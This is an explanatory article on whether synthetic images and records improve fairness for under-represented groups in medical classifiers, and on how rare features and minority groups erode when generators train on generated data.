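The same synthetic images harmed a classifier when they far outnumbered 500 real ones, but helped when training ended on real images. The synthetic images' demographic balance also seemed to matter. When training started with synthetic images that copied the skewed demographics of the real data, the final classifier did worse than one trained only on real images, no matter how many real images followed.

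The comparison with real data is seriously flawed because, according to the paper's description of its data, the generator had trained on the same set of scans that the researchers used to test the classifiers. The synthetic images could therefore have contained information about the test patients. This problem affects balanced and unbalanced synthetic images alike, so the comparison between those two is more trustworthy.

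The paper also describes its best method as 100 times more efficient with real data, because the classifier needed only 585 real images. The 585 excludes the 62,829 labelled images used to train the generator. It is also unclear how well balanced the synthetic set was by age. A separate classifier recognised the requested age group in only about a third of similar synthetic images, compared with the fifth expected from random guessing.

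Ibrahim and colleagues also used synthetic scans to test how well a classifier works for groups with few real scans. The ranking of groups on the synthetic test nearly matched the ranking on a large real test, and was much closer to it than the ranking on a small real test. But the large real test again included scans from the generator's training data. For groups with at least 1,500 images in the small real test, that test's estimates were closer to the large test's than the synthetic estimates were.

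### Whether reweighting would do as well

A developer can also give rare cases more weight in training without generating data. Suppose a hospital has data on 950 patients from one group and 50 from another. It could multiply the training error on each of the 50 by 19, or add 900 generated patient records to the smaller group. If the generator reproduced that group perfectly, both methods would on average give the classifier the same training objective. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows this equivalence for unlimited data.

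A real generator may have learned the smaller group from the same 50 patients. It can improve on reweighting by filling the gaps between those patients sensibly, or by drawing on other data, such as the images that Stable Diffusion learned from before anyone adapted it to X-rays. It can also introduce errors. Ma and colleagues study the gap in true positive rates, which is the difference between two groups in the fraction of real cases that the classifier finds. Under their assumptions, full balancing narrows this gap by at least

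benefit of perfect balancing − C · √ε

where C is a constant and ε is the generator's error, weighted by how many synthetic cases each group receives. A group that needs many synthetic cases because it has few real ones therefore contributes most to the error.

They compared the methods on simulated data, using SMOTE, a technique from 2002 that creates new cases by interpolating between similar real ones. Each method either balanced all combinations of group and outcome, or chose how much to add to each combination by testing on real cases:

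| Method | Gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0 |
| Reweighting, fully balanced | 23.6 |
| SMOTE, fully balanced | 21.4 |
| Reweighting, tuned amounts | 16.7 |
| SMOTE, tuned amounts | 14.5 |

Synthetic cases beat reweighting by about 2 points, while tuning the amounts gained about 7. Comparing carefully tuned synthetic data with plain reweighting could therefore make the benefit of tuning look like a benefit of the generator. Ma and colleagues also tried a diffusion model on criminal reoffending data, with sex as the group. When they limited the loss of accuracy, the diffusion model narrowed the gap about as much as SMOTE did.

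Other simulations were less favourable to generators. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, simulated patient records for two groups, one of them under-represented. When symptoms predicted the outcome the same way in both groups, every method only added noise. When the relationship differed between groups, reweighting, oversampling and SMOTE all helped the smaller group, but CTGAN, a neural generator, had much less effect. Kumar and Rose also predicted deaths among heart-failure patients at two hospital systems and concluded that the effect on fairness depends on the type of classifier and on how similar the new patients are to those in the training data.

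These results are for tables of numbers, where a pretrained image generator's outside knowledge does not help. Few such comparisons exist for images. Ktena and colleagues found that synthetic images did better on skin conditions than either oversampling or a loss function designed for imbalanced data. Jiang, Subedar and Tickoo (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification*, describe the benefits of such loss functions as marginal. Moroianu and colleagues did not test a reweighted classifier.

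None of these studies directly compared thousands of synthetic images with a few more real patients from the rare group. Moroianu and colleagues found that a classifier trained first on synthetic images needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match one trained on 66,000. But the generator had learned from about 68,000 real X-rays, so the result does not mean that a hospital could have collected fewer real X-rays.

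### Conditions the generator has hardly seen

A generator can sometimes combine features that it learned separately. For example, one trained on images of a lesion on light skin and on images of dark skin may be able to produce the lesion on dark skin. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (Carrión and Norouzi, 2026) uses this idea to transfer a rare lesion from a single photograph onto other skin tones and parts of the body. The method expanded a set of 656 images more than 400-fold. A malignancy classifier trained only on synthetic images was 86.4% accurate, and further training on real images raised this to 90.9%.

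The method still needs one photograph, though this is far less than most methods need. The transferred lesion can also be wrong, because some conditions look different on different skin. Inflammation that is red on light skin may look purple or brown on dark skin, so a method that pastes a red patch onto dark skin would teach the classifier to look for the wrong sign.

Other methods also depend on real examples of the condition. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) adapted a diffusion model to a rare X-ray finding with about 50 real images. A moderate number of synthetic images improved the classifier, but adding more had diminishing returns. *LoGex* (2024) describes a sampling correction for very rare tissue types, which adjusts the starting noise and the prompt until a classifier trained on real examples of the rare type confidently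 recognises it. A generator that has no information about a disease from images, text or another model can only produce it by accident, and nobody would know how to label the result.

Synthetic images can also affect groups that the developer did not target. In *Causal Disentanglement for Robust Long-tail Medical Image Generation* (2025), synthetic X-rays improved a classifier's results for rare conditions but slightly worsened them for common ones. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) generated X-rays to break the link between a chest disease and sex. One of its methods produced many images of healthy young patients and sick old ones, which strengthened the link between the disease and age.

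Some studies have not yet measured whether their generated images reduce bias. For *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026), researchers generated 808 images of dark skin for a dataset in which 7.94% of the images showed it. They plan to test on real images only and to report results separately for each skin tone. So far, the work shows that a model can generate such images, but not that patients with dark skin would get better diagnoses. Fayyad, Bayasi and colleagues' *LesionGen* (2025) provides more relevant evidence. It reports that classifiers trained only on synthetic skin images were about as accurate as those trained on real ones, with notable gains for the worst-served group.

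### When generators learn from generated data

Generated images and text also end up in the training data of new generators, and rare features can then disappear by chance. If a generator learns from 100 examples, a feature with a true share of 1% has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of appearing in none of them. If each new generator learns only from 100 outputs of the previous one and copies their shares exactly, a lost feature can never return, and the probability that it has been lost rises to 53% after the second sample and about 73% after the fifth.

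Most such chains lose the feature, but it becomes more common in the few where it survives. The average share over many chains therefore stays at 1%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the loss.

Chance matters much less in large samples. In 10,000 examples, a feature with a 1% share is practically certain to appear. But a small bias in the sampler can gradually remove it. If each generation of models draws the feature at 80% of the share it learned, ten generations reduce that share from 1% to about 0.1%. Strong guidance can cause this kind of bias, as the experiments on sampling settings showed.

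A feature that has vanished can return if training includes fresh real data. If half of each generation's 100 training examples are real, the feature has a 39% chance of returning in the next generation. If there are many real examples, it will rarely vanish.

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known that models trained on generated data gradually lose rare events, an effect they called model collapse. In the same year, Wyllie and colleagues found that this feedback loop disproportionately reduces the representation of minority groups. Later research, which *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises, found that the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data that developers keep, and how the size of the training set changes.

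### When the share survives but the variety does not

Keeping some real data does not always preserve what is typical of a rare group. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained a series of image generators on small pictures of clothing. Each round combined a fixed number of fresh real images with outputs from the previous model, some of which were randomly altered. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the outputs as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

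This result occurred because the disturbances changed some pictures of other clothing enough that the classifier counted them as bags, while real-looking bags drifted away from the typical form. An auditor who counted only bags would have found no problem. If a social group's images changed in the same way, its share could stay constant while fewer and fewer of the images resembled its members. The experiment used small samples and a deliberate disturbance, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how fast this happens in commercial systems.

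Language models can develop a similar problem. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it had generated. The original human-written set had equal numbers of biographies for 28 professions, and every generated set kept that balance. In the "seeded" version of the experiment, the model continued the opening words of human-written biographies. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote new biographies from three human-written examples.

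After each round, the researchers tested how well the model identified the professions in other human-written biographies. The gender gap in the table combines the differences between women and men across professions, and a larger number means less equal treatment. The knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice exam, where guessing gives about 25%:

| Round | Gender gap, seeded | Knowledge, seeded | Gender gap, few-shot | Knowledge, few-shot |
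|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

In the first seeded round, the gender gap grew while the knowledge score barely changed. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before ordinary measures show a problem. The later few-shot rounds complicate this conclusion, because the gap returned almost to its starting value. But by then the model was answering the exam no better than chance and had become worse at identifying professions, and a model that fails for everyone can have a small gap. The table also doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

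### Rebalancing the loop

A developer could correct the shares in each generation's outputs before training the next model. In the example of the sampler that draws a feature at 80% of its learned share, keeping outputs with the feature at 1.25 times the rate of the others would stop the gradual decline. This works only while the feature still appears, and repeating a few remaining examples adds no variety, as with the repeated worm pictures described earlier.

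The biography experiment partly tests such balancing. The gender gap grew even with equal numbers of biographies for every profession, because balancing the professions does not control how the model writes about women and men within each one.

Selecting outputs by quality can worsen the loss of diversity. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied institutions that filter synthetic data by comparing it with their own real data. A hospital with few dark-skinned patients might discard good images of dark skin because they look unlike its own records. The researchers prove that such filtering speeds up model collapse. In their experiments, using reference data that combined information from several institutions, without sharing raw records, reduced the loss.

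Developers can also change how the next model learns. *ForTIFAI* (2025) made language models ignore words that they already predicted with high confidence, which are often typical of machine-written text. The models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. This delays the loss of rare features, but a feature that has disappeared from both the model and its training data can return only if a new real example is added.
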